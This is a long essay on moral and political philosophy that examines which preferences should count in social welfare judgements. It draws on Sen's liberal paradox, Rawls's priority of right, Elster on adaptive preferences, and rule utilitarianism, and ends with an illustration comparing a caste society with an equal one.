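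Their measure also depends on which options are on the list. If somebody ranks y directly above x, adding an option that he ranks between them turns a mild objection into a strong one. Blau's comparison avoids this problem, because adding options doesn't change whether one gap contains another. Saari and Petron mention that one could refine their condition, for example by using utilities instead of ranks. But better measurement wouldn't distinguish Vera from Prude, who might mind just as intensely.

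The obvious difference between them is that smoke gets into Vera's lungs, while Lewd's reading affects Prude only because he knows about it and disapproves. We could adopt the rule that a choice belongs to the person who makes it unless it affects somebody else other than through that person's opinion of it. The rule gets both cases right, and it is probably close to what most people think. But it relies on how the choice affects people, which no ranking contains, and on a judgement that such effects create a claim. It also can't settle every case. If a man builds a high wall on his own land and it blocks the light to his neighbour's kitchen, she loses the light whatever she thinks of the wall, but whether she may stop him depends on whether she has a right to that light.

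Saari and Petron note that noise laws usually take effect only when someone complains. A complaint shows that a person minds the noise enough to report it, but it counts only because the law already covers loud music. The police would not act on a neighbour's complaint about the colour of somebody's shirt, however much he minded it.

People argue about such assignments and change them. In Saari and Petron's account of restaurants in the 1980s, people could smoke without sanction because non-smokers had too little power, or too few rights, to stop them. When non-smokers gained power, both sides made claims and counter-claims, and the question reached the legislatures. Diners may have disliked smoke just as much before the change as after.

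### Rights as permitted moves

Some of Sen's critics thought he had described rights wrongly. When two early critics, Hillinger and Lapham, disputed his result, Sen observed that they were questioning his definition of liberalism and not the theorem. Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, proposed a different definition, in which people first exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and a social ranking may then guide the remaining choices. On this definition, Prude's right not to read the book is a freedom to leave it closed rather than a power to make society rank c above a.

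Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) developed this idea using game forms. A game form lists the moves open to each person and the outcome of each combination of moves, but not anyone's preferences. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, describe a version that divides the available moves into permissible and impermissible ones. On this account, people's rights are respected if nobody makes an impermissible move, whatever the outcome.

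An example about shirts shows why this might be better than Sen's definition. Ann and Ben each choose a white or a blue shirt without knowing what the other wants or will wear.

| Outcome | Ann's ranking | Ben's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Both wear white | 1st | 3rd |
| Both wear blue | 2nd | 4th |
| Ann white, Ben blue | 3rd | 1st |
| Ann blue, Ben white | 4th | 2nd |

Ann wants her shirt to match Ben's, and Ben wants the shirts to differ. Both are cautious, so each picks the shirt, white or blue, whose worst possible result is less bad. For Ann, the worst result of wearing white is her third choice and the worst result of wearing blue is her fourth, so she wears white. The same is true of Ben, so both wear white. Ben would have preferred to be in blue while Ann was in white, and that outcome differs from the actual one only in his shirt. If he is decisive over that pair, as Sen's condition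 would make him, society has violated his right even though nobody stopped him from wearing blue.

These preferences produce a cycle even without the Pareto condition if Ann and Ben are each decisive over every pair of outcomes that differ only in their own shirt. If both are in white, Ben prefers to wear blue. Ann then prefers blue for herself, Ben prefers to return to white, and so does Ann, which puts both back in white. Every outcome is therefore worse than another. Saari and Petron construct a cycle of this kind from a game with no stable outcome in fixed choices. A theory of permitted moves avoids the cycle because Ann and Ben each choose a shirt and the result stands, without any need to rank all four outcomes.

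The book example doesn't fit this theory well. As Pattanaik and Xu point out, if there is only one copy and either man could read it, somebody has to allocate it. Giving each man his own copy makes it a proper game and adds a fourth outcome in which both read (d). From best to worst, Prude might rank the outcomes c, a, b, d, and Lewd d, a, b, c. Whatever the other man does, Prude prefers not to read and Lewd prefers to read. If both follow these preferences, the outcome is b, although both would prefer a. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a connection Ben Fine noticed in 1975. The men reach b by exercising their rights, without a cycle or any violation of a right. They might do better if a new book arrived every month, since Lewd could refrain from reading as long as Prude kept reading. Whether that works depends on how much they care about later books.

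So the theory gives a more convincing account of what it means to have a right, but it doesn't remove the conflict between rights and unanimity. It also still requires us to assign choices to people in advance. Before Vera and Sam can play, we have to say whether Sam may light a cigarette without asking her. In one game form he may, and in another he may only if she agrees. We can't choose between the game forms by examining them, because the permissions are part of their descriptions. Peleg makes the assignment explicit in an axiomatic treatment of rights, where a constitution consists of a set of rights, an assignment of those rights to groups of people, and the resulting distribution of power.

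Preferences also matter in the theory that describes rights as lists of permitted moves, which was supposed to do without them. Pattanaik and Xu observe that in most modern societies an employer may dismiss an employee, but not for being a Muslim. The move is the same in both cases, so a list of permitted moves can't distinguish them unless it refers to motives. They think this problem arises for practically every right to do something, since such rights also protect people from punishment for using them. A full description of freedom of religion therefore has to include the motives an employer may not act on. This is again a filter on preferences, but it restricts which preferences people may act on instead of which ones are counted in social aggregation.

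Suzumura (2011) separates three problems: how to describe rights formally, how a society realises them, and how it confers them on people. Game forms mainly address the first. *Individual Rights and Social Evaluations* (Pattanaik and Suzumura 1996) offers a framework that could help with the third. In its model, people rank combinations of an outcome and the procedure that produced it, so their preferences can help determine which rights to confer.

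Vera may want clean air and also want it to be hers by right rather than a favour from Sam. Sam may want to be free to smoke even on days when he doesn't. The framework can record both wishes. But Vera and Sam will probably disagree about the rules as much as about the smoke, and recording their preferences doesn't settle how much each should count. If forty smokers share the room with Vera and we count everyone's preferences equally, the smokers may well get both the right to smoke and the outcome they want.

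## Rawls's answer that justice decides which interests count

In the case of the forty smokers, Rawls would not have let numbers decide who has a right to the air. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), he argued that a society must settle what its members owe one another before it considers what they want.

### The priority of right

He called this the priority of right. The right is what people owe one another, and the good is what is worth wanting in a person's own life. Utilitarians define the good first, as the satisfaction of preferences, and then define the right as whatever produces the most of it. Rawls reversed the order, so that principles of justice limit the aims people may pursue, and an interest that can be satisfied only by violating them has no value and can't outweigh anything. *A Theory of Justice* opens with the related claim that the rights secured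 by justice are not subject to "the calculus of social interests".

On this view, nobody has to measure the spectators' enjoyment in the square. Rawls discussed a similar case, in which people enjoy discriminating against others or raise their own self-respect by giving others less freedom. A utilitarian must weigh these pleasures by their strength, and can refuse to indulge them only if doing so would cause harm on balance. For Rawls, a man who enjoys seeing others with less freedom has no claim to that enjoyment. The same reasoning applies to the wish for deference, because X wants the people who step off the pavement for him to have less freedom to use the street than he has, even if he is fond of them.

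Rawls derived his principles from an imaginary agreement made in what he called the original position. The parties choose principles for the basic structure of society without knowing their own place in it, their talents or their aims. Harsanyi's impartial observer also doesn't know who he will be, but he favours the show because he counts the spectators' taste for humiliation among his prospects. Rawls's parties instead try to secure what they will need whatever their aims turn out to be. Rawls thought they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, as extensive as possible. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged and are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity. The first has priority over the second.

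In *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, which appeared in 1982 in the same collection as Harsanyi's *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Rawls explained which claims count under these principles. They are claims to what he called primary goods:

- the basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and conscience
- freedom of movement and choice of occupation
- the powers that come with positions of responsibility
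- income and wealth
- the social conditions that support self-respect

Rawls imagined a society in which half the people love contemplation and the care of nature, and half love risk and rivalry. Each half finds the other's way of life distasteful. Harsanyi would compare their satisfactions by imaginative empathy. Rawls thought the two ways of life had no common measure, but that both groups could agree they need liberties and an income.

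Rawls therefore had two filters. The first removes interests that require injustice, and the second ignores all preferences when people make claims on the basic structure. The difference matters when the agency has to flood either Y's field or Z's. If flooding either would be just, X's delight in Y's loss doesn't require an injustice, so the first filter doesn't remove it. The second does, because delight is not a primary good, but it would also remove a villager's innocent love of the view across Z's field. Rawls limited this problem by using primary goods only for questions about the basic structure, so we may still consider what people want in other decisions, such as choosing a birthday present.

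Rawls also thought that Sen's paradox could not arise in his theory. In his view, nobody can waive a basic liberty, an agreement to do so has no legal force, and other people's wishes to limit it never count in the social calculation. If the freedom to choose one's reading is a basic liberty, no court may enforce the contract between Prude and Lewd. This rule is stricter than Gibbard's solution, but Prude may still read the book as a favour to Lewd.

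Seleme (2004), in *¿Puede el utilitarismo ser deontológico?*, distinguishes two ways in which a theory can give priority to the right. It can define the good partly by moral requirements, or it can use a test of right action other than maximising the good. Harsanyi excludes malice from the total on moral grounds, so his definition of the good already depends on moral requirements, as Rawls's does. Unlike Rawls, he still makes maximising the total his test of right action.

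### The central argument

Rawls did not attack Harsanyi's filter in numbered steps, but his view supports the following argument.

1. Some preferences should not count in social utility, even if the people who hold them are calm and well informed.
2. We can't identify these preferences by how strong they are, by the information behind them or by their content.
3. We can identify them by whether satisfying them would conflict with what other people are entitled to.
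4. What people are entitled to depends on the basic structure that a just community would have.
5. Therefore, we need an account of that basic structure before we can decide which preferences to add up.

Smart and Hare rejected the first premise. A reader who accepts that the pleasure of fifty spectators can offset half of their victim's suffering may reject it too. Someone who counts every preference and then lets rights block the worst results, as Dworkin's practical remedy does, still needs an account of entitlements to know what those rights are.

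The second premise is more exposed, because a single successful test of strength, information or content would refute it.

### How strongly people want something and how urgently they need it

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known example against weighing preferences by their strength in *Preference and Urgency* (1975). A man would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. He wants the monument more than the food, but his claim on other people for help building it is weaker than a claim for help getting enough to eat. Scanlon called the strength of such a claim its urgency. Suppose a town can either buy the man stone for his monument or feed a hungry stranger, and on a common scale the stone is worth 10 units to him and the meals are worth 8 to the stranger. Buying the stone would produce more total utility, but most people would feed the stranger.

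This looks odd under preference autonomy, because if the man were hungry, the town would owe him meals but not the monument, which he wants more. The town seems to be telling him what is good for him. De Vita answers that we can accept the man's own judgement of what is good for him and still judge how much other people should have to give up for it. The town can let him sell his food to buy stone while refusing to treat his devotion as a reason to give him a larger share.

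Rawls used the same distinction in his reply to Arrow, who had compared a gourmet with expensive tastes to a person with modest ones. He argued that citizens help form their own tastes. The person with modest tastes has presumably adjusted them to the income he could expect, and it would be unfair to give him less to spare somebody else the consequences of poor foresight or self-discipline. Society provides fair shares, and individuals adapt their aims to them. In matters of justice, Rawls wrote, "Desires and wants, however intense, are not by themselves reasons".

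The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Rawls had contradicted himself. Rawls denied that the talented and hard-working deserve larger shares, partly because upbringing and luck shape people's abilities and even their willingness to make an effort. But upbringing and luck also shape tastes, so it seems inconsistent to hold people responsible for their tastes. De Vita replies that Rawls's principles don't require judging how a person came by his tastes. Under those principles, he gets a fair share whether he cultivated a love of wine or picked it up from his parents.

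This reply removes the contradiction, but it means that a man whose parents raised him to have an expensive taste gets no more than somebody who acquired one on purpose. Illness is a more serious problem, because an equal income would leave a person who needs costly treatment much worse off than his neighbours, and his need is not a taste he failed to adjust. Rawls put such cases aside by assuming that everyone's capacities fall within a normal range. He conceded that if nobody could work out a solution even for ordinary medical needs, his theory might have to abandon primary goods. For special needs, he suggested adding something like Sen's measure of what people are able to do.

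The monument example is good evidence that strength is the wrong test, but weaker evidence for the fourth premise. A hungry person's claim seems urgent because human beings need food, and we can know that without knowing anything about institutions. Scanlon considered this view and another, on which people construct a standard of urgency because they need one they can all accept despite their different preferences. Rawls's view was closer to the second. For him, the relevant needs are those of citizens who have to cooperate on fair terms, so deciding what is urgent already involves a view about what kind of society they should have.

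### Resentment and envy

Harsanyi's list includes both envy and resentment, which is a reason to doubt that information and content are enough. Rawls distinguished the two in sections 80 and 81 of his book. Envy is hostility towards people who have more than we do, even though their advantage takes nothing from us. An envious person will give something up if that makes them lose more. Envy requires no moral principle, whereas resentment is a moral feeling, and a person who resents having less must be prepared to explain how an institution is unjust or how somebody has wronged him.

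Suppose Maya earns £400 a week as a clerk and Paul, who does the same job, earns £500. She would accept a cut to £390 if his pay fell to £390 as well. At one firm, Paul earns more because he works evenings, which anyone may volunteer to do. At another, he earns more because the manager pays men more. Maya could rank the pay packets the same way and just as strongly at both firms, and be right about everyone's hours and wages. But her wish to see Paul lose £110 looks like envy at the first firm and justified resentment at the second.

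Harsanyi's correction for error can't separate the two cases unless it covers mistakes about justice. If Maya believes that Paul works no evenings, we can correct her by showing her the rota. But if she knows about his evenings and still believes that the firm wrongs her, we need a view about fair pay to tell her that she is mistaken. Counting this view among the "relevant facts" would bring a theory of justice into the definition of true preferences.

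A utilitarian can respond by dropping the distinction, counting Maya's wish for more money at both firms and ignoring her wish for Paul to have less. This is a good response as long as the firm can raise her pay without lowering Paul's. But suppose the second firm can spend only £900 a week on the two of them, so paying her fairly means paying each £450. She then gains £50 and he loses £50. If the money matters equally to both, the total is the same under either arrangement, and her complaint adds nothing in favour of equal pay.

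The response also misclassifies some people. A slave might be willing to go hungry for a week to see his owner lose every slave he has, and a man might be willing to go hungry to see his neighbour's new car wrecked. Both would suffer a loss so that another person suffers a greater one. If we exclude both preferences as hostile, we treat the slave's grievance as no better than the other man's spite. Harsanyi wanted to exclude "clearly" antisocial preferences, which suggests that he would have wanted to distinguish the two, but to do so he would have to judge that slavery wrongs the slave.

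People often present their envy as a complaint about justice. Rawls considered the conservative suspicion that demands for equality come from envy, and Freud's theory that the sense of justice itself grows out of envy and jealousy. He admitted that some apparent resentment is really envy, and that envy might motivate a demand for strict equality. But he assumed that the parties in the original position feel no envy, so if they would choose a principle, we can't dismiss a complaint based on it merely because some of the people making it are envious. He also thought that an inequality could be large enough to damage people's self-respect, and that their envy would then be excusable. Our judgement of envy may therefore depend on the institutions that produced the inequality.

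The other two items on the list, sadism and malice, are different because we can recognise them by their content alone. We only need to know that a person wants somebody to suffer for its own sake. The second premise therefore has to mean that no test of strength, information or content identifies all the preferences that we should exclude, since it would be false if it meant that content never identifies any of them. This weaker premise is enough for the argument, provided that some of the other preferences depend on entitlements.

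### Fair shares

Greed is the best example. In *Contemporary Political Philosophy* (1990), Kymlicka argued that a wish for more than one's fair share of resources is illegitimate even if it is entirely personal. The crowd's wish to divide the man's savings is one such wish. According to Kymlicka, treating people as equals includes protecting each person's fair share from other people's wants. If so, we have to know what the fair shares are before we add up people's wishes for more.

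A utilitarian may reply that he already treats people as equals, because he gives the man's interests the same weight as anyone else's. Kymlicka took this reply seriously in 1988. As Seleme explains, he held that utilitarians could start from everybody's right to equal treatment, take this to mean equal weight for everyone's interests, and maximise total utility only as a result. They would then agree with Rawls that the right comes first, but disagree with him about what equal treatment requires. Seleme denies that this makes utilitarianism compatible with the priority of right, because for Rawls a utilitarian treats utility as the final test, with no higher principle behind it.

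If utilitarians treat equal weights as the final test, the man in the square has no further complaint when the crowd takes his savings, but if they treat them only as a way of respecting people as equals, he can argue that this way of counting fails to respect him. The second view seems more attractive, but it requires utilitarians to judge the sum by a principle about how to treat people, so the crowd's total is no longer enough to justify taking his savings.

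The third premise needs a correction, because entitlements apply to ways of satisfying a wish rather than to the wish. A man who wants his neighbour's flat may offer to buy it, and if she accepts, nobody has a complaint. The same wish becomes illegitimate if he asks the council to evict her. Harsanyi excluded part of a person's character from social utility, but nothing in this man's character needs excluding. Rawls's formulation works better because it concerns interests that require a violation of justice, and the man's interest in the flat requires one only if his neighbour won't sell.

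Even with this correction, the premise doesn't cover everything Harsanyi wanted to exclude. Suppose the village owns the plaque that X wants to smash out of spite, and nobody else minds. Smashing it need not violate anybody's entitlements. Justice would exclude greed, but a utilitarian who wants to disregard harmless spite like X's would still need the argument from goodwill, or something like it.

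Another doubt concerns Rawls's claim that unjust interests have no value. Suppose a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked hut and burns the owner's chairs to keep warm. Her interest in survival conflicts with his property rights, but it would be absurd to give it no weight. A follower of Rawls can answer that just property law would include an exception for emergencies, so she violates nobody's rights. That is probably correct, but then people still have to weigh interests, such as the hiker's life against the owner's chairs, when they decide what the rights are.

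Harsanyi objected to absolute priorities in general. According to Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, he argued that people acting together usually accept finite trade-offs, both between social groups and between goods such as liberty and income. This is a reasonable objection to Rawls's ranking of the two principles, since a very small gain in liberty might not be worth a very large loss of income. But as Fleurbaey and colleagues note, Harsanyi allowed some absolute priorities, such as that of moral duties over non-moral interests. His exclusion of malicious preferences is also absolute, because they don't count however many people hold them. We can accept Rawls's view that unjust interests don't count while rejecting his ranking of liberty above income.

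### Rights that don't depend on institutions

Under the fourth premise, entitlements depend on the basic structure a just community would have. They can't depend on the existing structure, because if legal rights were the standard, the filter would allow any preference that an unjust law supports. For example, where the law bans black families from certain streets, a buyer's preference for keeping them out doesn't conflict with anyone's legal rights.

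But some entitlements don't seem to depend on a basic structure. If two strangers were shipwrecked on an island with no laws, it would still be wrong for one to torture the other for fun. Nozick and other followers of John Locke hold that people have such rights before they have a state, and that institutions must respect these rights. The man in the square could well have a right of this kind not to be humiliated.

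His savings are a harder case, because how much he is entitled to keep depends on tax and inheritance laws, which contracts courts enforce, and what his employer was allowed to pay him. Even on Nozick's view that he owns whatever he got through a series of fair transfers, somebody has to decide which transfers are fair. Assigning private choices raises a similar problem, since Sam's right to smoke in a shared room depends on who has a say over the air there.

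The more convincing premise is therefore that entitlements depend partly on a just basic structure and partly on rights that any such structure must respect. The conclusion then becomes that, before adding up preferences, we need an account of people's rights and shares, which includes an account of just institutions and may include more. This leaves open where the account comes from. A utilitarian might still try to derive it from preferences at an earlier stage, but would then have to answer the charge of circularity.

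### Preferences that institutions produce

In *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1977), Rawls gave another reason for starting with institutions. He argued that an economic system satisfies people's current wants and also shapes their future ones, because people base their ambitions partly on what they can realistically expect. If we judge a system by how well it satisfies preferences, we use a measure that the system has influenced.

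De Vita cites research from 1980s São Paulo, which found that residents of the city's eastern districts were more likely than residents of the southern districts to regard health care as a priority, and more willing to campaign for it. This was despite the southern districts having fewer health facilities. De Vita thinks this was because public investment in the east had taught people there to value health care and demand more of it. The eastern residents may also have got more investment because they were better at campaigning. On either explanation, a government that spent money where people asked for it most strongly would have favoured the districts that already had more facilities.

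Elster studied the psychology behind this in *Sour Grapes*, an essay in the same collection as Rawls's. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive if a person has lowered his wants to fit his options without intending to. He distinguished such adaptation from learning. Suppose a farm labourer moves reluctantly to a city and comes to prefer it to the countryside. If he would prefer the countryside again after moving back, he has merely adapted each time, but if he would still prefer the city, he has probably learned something about it.

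Elster used the Industrial Revolution to show why adaptation is a problem for utilitarians. The numbers below are invented but fit the pattern he described. They show the total satisfaction people would get from three societies, first with the tastes villagers had before industrialisation and then with the tastes industrialisation produced.

| Society | With villagers' tastes | With industrial tastes |
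|---|---|---|
| Villages before industry | 10 | 3 |
| Early industrial towns | 7 | 6 |
| An industrial society with wider benefits | 6 | 9 |

The villagers want to stay as they are. Their grandchildren in the towns don't want to go back, although they are less satisfied, with 6 units instead of 10. Each generation prefers its own society, so we can't choose between the two from rankings alone. If we add up satisfaction, we have to conclude that the villages were better than the early towns. Elster rejected that conclusion, since the villagers may have been content only because they could not expect anything better. He thought greater freedom to form one's own wants could sometimes outweigh a loss of satisfaction.

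Elster's objection to utilitarianism is about autonomy rather than justice. He proposed that a preference is suspect if it reverses when the person's options change, so that he strictly prefers one thing to another with one set of options and has the opposite preference with a different set. If this test worked, we could identify adaptive preferences without knowing what options people should have had. Elster admitted that he could not define an autonomous want, but he could identify some wants that were not autonomous.

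The test can show that somebody has adapted, but we also need to know whether to do anything about it. A plantation owner who loses his slaves when the law frees them may be miserable at first, but after ten years come to prefer a small farm that he runs himself. A woman who grew up in slavery may prefer to stay with her owner because she has never been able to consider anything else. Both have adapted to a lack of options, and both might reverse their preferences if their options changed. Yet we would disregard her contentment when deciding whether to free her, and nobody would disregard his in order to give him back his slaves. We treat the two cases differently because she should have had the options she lacked, while he should never have been allowed to own slaves.

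The child in north-east Brazil who works instead of going to school raises the same issue. He may rank income above school for either of two reasons. If he wants to go to school but his family needs his wages to eat, his preferences haven't adapted to his circumstances. He would prefer school to work if his family had enough food either way, and a utilitarian can recommend a grant to replace his wages. De Vita is concerned with the other possibility, that school is so far from the boy's life that he and his parents see little value in it. If a grant left him free to choose, he might then take the money and go on working.

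Harsanyi could say that the boy's true preference is the one he would have if he understood what education offers. That would often give the right result, but it depends on which life we ask the boy to imagine. If he is well informed about his actual life, he knows that no school is open to him. If we ask what he would want after ten years of schooling, we are imagining him with an option he doesn't have, and we could equally ask what he would want after ten years of owning private yachts, which he might also come to value. We choose schooling because we think every child should have it, and we don't think that about yachts.

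Rawls's theory has a related difficulty. In a note, Elster points out that if one person has more income and another has more of the powers that come with responsible positions, neither has more of every primary good. We then have to decide how much each good matters. If we ask people what they prefer, those who have never held such positions may say they don't care about them. Rawls would instead rank the goods by what free and equal citizens need to form their aims and cooperate fairly. That avoids the influence of adaptive preferences, but only because he has already decided what kind of citizens a just society should have.

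De Vita argues that if a distribution of goods has led people to prefer it, their preference isn't enough to make it fair. Suppose most parents in a region without schools want to keep things as they are because they need their children's wages. In a similar region that has had free schools for thirty years, most parents also want to keep things as they are. Each arrangement has the support of the people who grew up under it, so if we judged only by counting their preferences, we would approve of both.

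## Whether utilitarians can derive the basic structure from preferences

Utilitarians can agree that we need to know people's rights and shares before we add up their preferences, and still hold that these rights and shares come from preferences. On this view, we first add up preferences to choose a society's institutions, and those institutions then determine which preferences count. If that works, Rawls can be right that justice determines which interests count, and utilitarians can still calculate what is just from people's preferences.

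### Choosing a code before choosing an act

Harsanyi defended a theory of this kind, rule utilitarianism. A rule utilitarian follows the rule that would produce the most utility if everyone who accepts the theory followed it, whereas an act utilitarian takes everyone else's conduct as given and does whatever would produce the most utility.

Suppose 1,000 voters strongly favour a measure, 800 people will certainly vote against it, and voting is a small nuisance. If the thousand are act utilitarians, each has reason to vote only if he expects exactly 800 of the others to vote, because otherwise his vote won't change the result. That is very unlikely, so most stay at home and the measure fails. If the thousand are rule utilitarians, they have to choose between all of them voting and none of them voting, so they all vote and the measure passes.

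Harsanyi thought the effects of rules on expectations and incentives mattered even more. One broken promise does little harm to trust in promises. But if everyone knew that people could break a promise whenever this did slightly more good than keeping it, few would work today for payment promised for tomorrow.

The same reasoning applies to the man whose savings the crowd wanted to divide. Taking his money would raise the total by 100 units on that occasion. But suppose everyone knew that crowds could do this, and 2,000 people each lost one unit because saving was no longer safe. Those losses would total 2,000 units. A utilitarian would therefore include property rights in the code without relying on Rawls, and could then dismiss the crowd's wish because the money belongs to somebody else.

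Riley describes Harsanyi's later version of the theory as a game with two stages. People first cooperate to choose the best code, and then each pursues his own advantage within it. Harsanyi also thought people value being free to choose, and gave this a utility of its own, V. Suppose a nurse could spend her evening visiting a lonely patient, which would produce 8 units of utility, or reading a novel, which would produce 5. She may do the less useful thing if

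W(novel) + V ≥ W(visit),

so if V is 4, she may stay at home with her book.

Like Hare's everyday rules, these rights are justified by their general effects and give way only in rare emergencies. But they depend on what people are like. In a chapter of the collection edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues, Riley notes that property rights are useful as incentives only because people favour themselves and their families, whereas saints would work and save without owning anything. Riley also finds no guarantee that the best code would contain the particular rights liberals want.

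### Ranking justice above other satisfactions

John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism might make these rights more secure. On Riley's reading, Mill held that satisfactions differ in kind, and that one kind can be worth more than another regardless of the amounts. He ranked the kind associated with justice highest, so a code of equal rights and duties takes absolute priority over all competing considerations.

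In his chapter in Fleurbaey and colleagues, Riley adapts Harsanyi's theory to fit this idea. For comparisons between kinds, he lets some outcomes outweigh everything else however small their probability, which expected utility theory forbids. A rational person would then risk one comfort for a greater one, but would not accept the slightest risk to his basic rights for any amount of comfort. The adapted theory has a ranked series of sums instead of a single sum, with the sum for basic rights first.

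Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because people will accept a slightly higher risk of robbery to live in a livelier town. It is also unclear who should decide which kinds rank highest. Riley suggests that Mill ranked the feeling of security highest, which is plausible because people need security whatever else they want. But he admits that the theory still needs an account of which actions are infinitely more valuable than others, and why. It relies on impersonal observers of exceptional wisdom and sympathy, and he concedes that it offers few clues about how anyone could become one. Someone who grew up thinking that deference holds society together might rank deference above security.

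In an essay in *The Limits of Utilitarianism*, edited by Miller and Williams (1982), David Lyons finds a different connection between utility and rights in Mill. As Lyons reads him, an act is wrong if it breaks a rule that is worth enforcing through law, public disapproval or guilt, once we include the burdens of enforcement. An act is not wrong merely because another would have done more good, which leaves room for generosity that goes beyond duty. But how burdensome a rule is to enforce depends on what people already think. A rule that the low-born must step off the pavement is easy to enforce where everybody, including the low-born, would be ashamed to see it broken.

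### Institutions for a world with exploiters

Bailey (1997), in *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice*, asks which institutions would do the most good among people who will exploit each other if they can. By his definition, one person exploits another if the first does better from their dealings than he would under the arrangement with the highest total utility.

Bailey uses this idea to rule out slavery. He thinks paid workers could do any work that slaves do. If workers can leave, employers have to pay them more for dangerous or unpleasant work, whereas a slave owner can ignore how bad the work is for the slave. So when we find slavery, we can be almost certain that it exists to exploit the slaves and not because it does the most good. This is a strong argument, and it doesn't assume that anyone has a right to be free.

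Bailey's argument about sadists depends on how well we can judge other people's feelings. Almost everyone has felt pain and fear, so we can judge a victim's suffering fairly well. Few of us can imagine a committed sadist's pleasures, and the sadist has a reason to exaggerate them. Even if millions of television viewers took mild pleasure in real suffering, Bailey would allow broadcasting it only if actors could not satisfy them and education could not change their tastes. He thinks both conditions are unlikely.

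These considerations would protect the man in the square in most real societies, but Bailey accepts that they might not in every society. He imagines a utopia in which everybody acts on the principle of utility and can easily compare one person's gains with another's losses. If nothing could cure its people of their taste for cruelty, they might keep an arena. Bailey replies that our moral intuitions developed in a world full of exploiters and are no guide to such a place. That may explain why the arena shocks us, but a person in the arena would suffer just as much in the utopia as here.

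The argument from knowledge can also work against the people it should protect. In a caste society, the judges and writers probably belong to the high caste. They know from experience how it feels to be denied the respect they expect, but may have little idea what it is like to be a sweeper. If they trust the comparisons they find easiest to make, they will discount the sweeper's suffering but not their own hurt pride.

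### Caste or equality

These theories all use utility to choose the institutions, so we have to ask which preferences count in that first calculation. The following example was invented for this report.

Five high-caste and five low-caste people must live under either a caste system or equality. Under the caste system, each high-caste person gets 10 units of utility from goods and 6 from others' deference, and each low-caste person gets 2 from goods. Under equality, all ten get 6 from goods, and each low-caste person gets 6 more from having the same standing as everyone else.

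| What we count | Total under caste | Total under equality |
|---|---|---|
| Everything people want | 5×16 + 5×2 = 90 | 5×6 + 5×12 = 90 |
| Only what caste entitles them to | 5×16 + 5×2 = 90 | 5×6 + 5×2 = 40 |
| Only what equality entitles them to | 5×6 + 5×2 = 40 | 5×6 + 5×12 = 90 |

In the second row, a low member gets 6 from goods under equality, which is 4 more than caste entitles him to, so we count only 2 and ignore his wish for equal standing. In the third row, we count only 6 of the 10 units that a high member gets from goods under caste, and ignore his wish for deference. Each structure wins by 90 to 40 under its own standard.

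This result holds whatever the numbers are. If we count people's gains only up to what a structure entitles them to, no alternative can have a higher total than the sum of those entitlements. A structure that gives everyone exactly what it entitles them to always reaches that sum. So every such structure does at least as well as any alternative by its own standard, however little it gives the worst off.

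We therefore can't use entitlements to filter the preferences and then use those preferences to justify the entitlements. We could look for a more basic code for choosing between caste and equality, but we would also need to know which preferences to count when choosing that code. Either this regress continues forever, or we stop at a standard that no sum of preferences has justified.

A utilitarian can reasonably reply that he doesn't need entitlements at the first stage. He can exclude malicious preferences by their content, so the spectators' enjoyment never enters the sum. He can then choose a code by adding up all the other preferences, and the code's property rights protect the man's savings from greed. This procedure isn't circular, so the illustration doesn't refute rule utilitarianism in general.

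But the method fails here because content isn't a good enough guide. The high members can want deference without bearing anyone ill will, so excluding malice doesn't remove that wish. Harsanyi's later exclusion of external preferences doesn't separate the wish for deference from the wish for equal standing, because both concern how other people should treat us. If we exclude only the wish for deference, equality has the higher total, 90 to 60. If we exclude both, the totals tie at 60. We would need a reason to treat the two wishes differently, and the most obvious one is that people are entitled to equal standing but not to deference.

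Bailey's account of what is good for a person runs into a similar problem. The philosopher John Broome suggested that being treated unjustly could itself make someone's life worse, even if they didn't mind. Bailey rejects this because it would let a utilitarian build any moral theory into an account of what is good for people. His rejection seems sensible if utilitarianism is supposed to tell us what justice is. But suppose the low members have accepted their place and would feel no better as equals. Their 6 units for standing then disappear, while the high members still enjoy deference, so caste scores higher, 90 to 60.

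### Counting everything at the first stage

We could avoid choosing a filter by counting every preference when we choose the code. Smart and Hare would presumably have done this. Its advantage is that we need only facts about what people want, though these may be hard to find.

In the illustration, counting everything gives a tie, and small changes can break it either way. With six high members and four low ones, caste wins by 104 to 84. With four high members and six low ones, equality wins by 96 to 76. A low-caste person's rights would then depend on how many people belonged to his caste. A utilitarian can fairly object that the example favours caste, because in real life equal shares usually produce more satisfaction from the same goods. That is probably true, but if caste organised work so well that each high member got 11 units from goods instead of 10, it would win the original tied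 case by 95 to 90.

The two structures would also give people different wants, as industrialisation did in Elster's example. Low members who grow up under caste may place no value on equal standing, in which case caste wins, as before. But if high members who grow up under equality find deference embarrassing and would get nothing from it, equality wins by 90 to 60. Each structure again wins when judged by the preferences people form under it, even though we have excluded no preferences, and correcting people's factual mistakes need not change this.

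Harsanyi's impartial observer has the same difficulty. With an equal chance of being any of the ten people, he expects 9 units under either structure. If he counts only the satisfactions that caste entitles people to, he expects 9 under caste and 4 under equality. He can't determine which satisfactions to count by adopting each person's tastes in turn.

Harsanyi also admitted that no one is rationally required to adopt the observer's point of view. He thought moral arguments could only establish conclusions of the form "if you want to act as an impartial and sympathetic observer would approve, do this". A high-caste person who doesn't want to be impartial may therefore be making no mistake in reasoning. This didn't trouble Harsanyi, because he thought people could discuss morality rationally only if they already shared a humane commitment. That seems reasonable, but it means his theory starts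 from a moral commitment as well as from preferences.

### Reflective equilibrium and reasonable rejection

Rawls justified principles by reflective equilibrium, in which we compare our principles with our considered judgements about particular cases and revise both until they fit together. Relying on these judgements need not be viciously circular, because any of them may have to change. Someone who thinks that nobody should suffer for another person's crimes, and that sweepers' children should be sweepers, has to explain why birth matters in one case and not in the other.

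Harsanyi distrusted moral intuitions because, he observed, most people brought up in warlike, slave-holding or caste societies were sure that their society's practices were right. If people in a caste society revised their principles to fit that conviction, their principles would support caste. Miller and Williams make the related point that utilitarians who claim to be putting common-sense morality in order could do so in several plausible ways.

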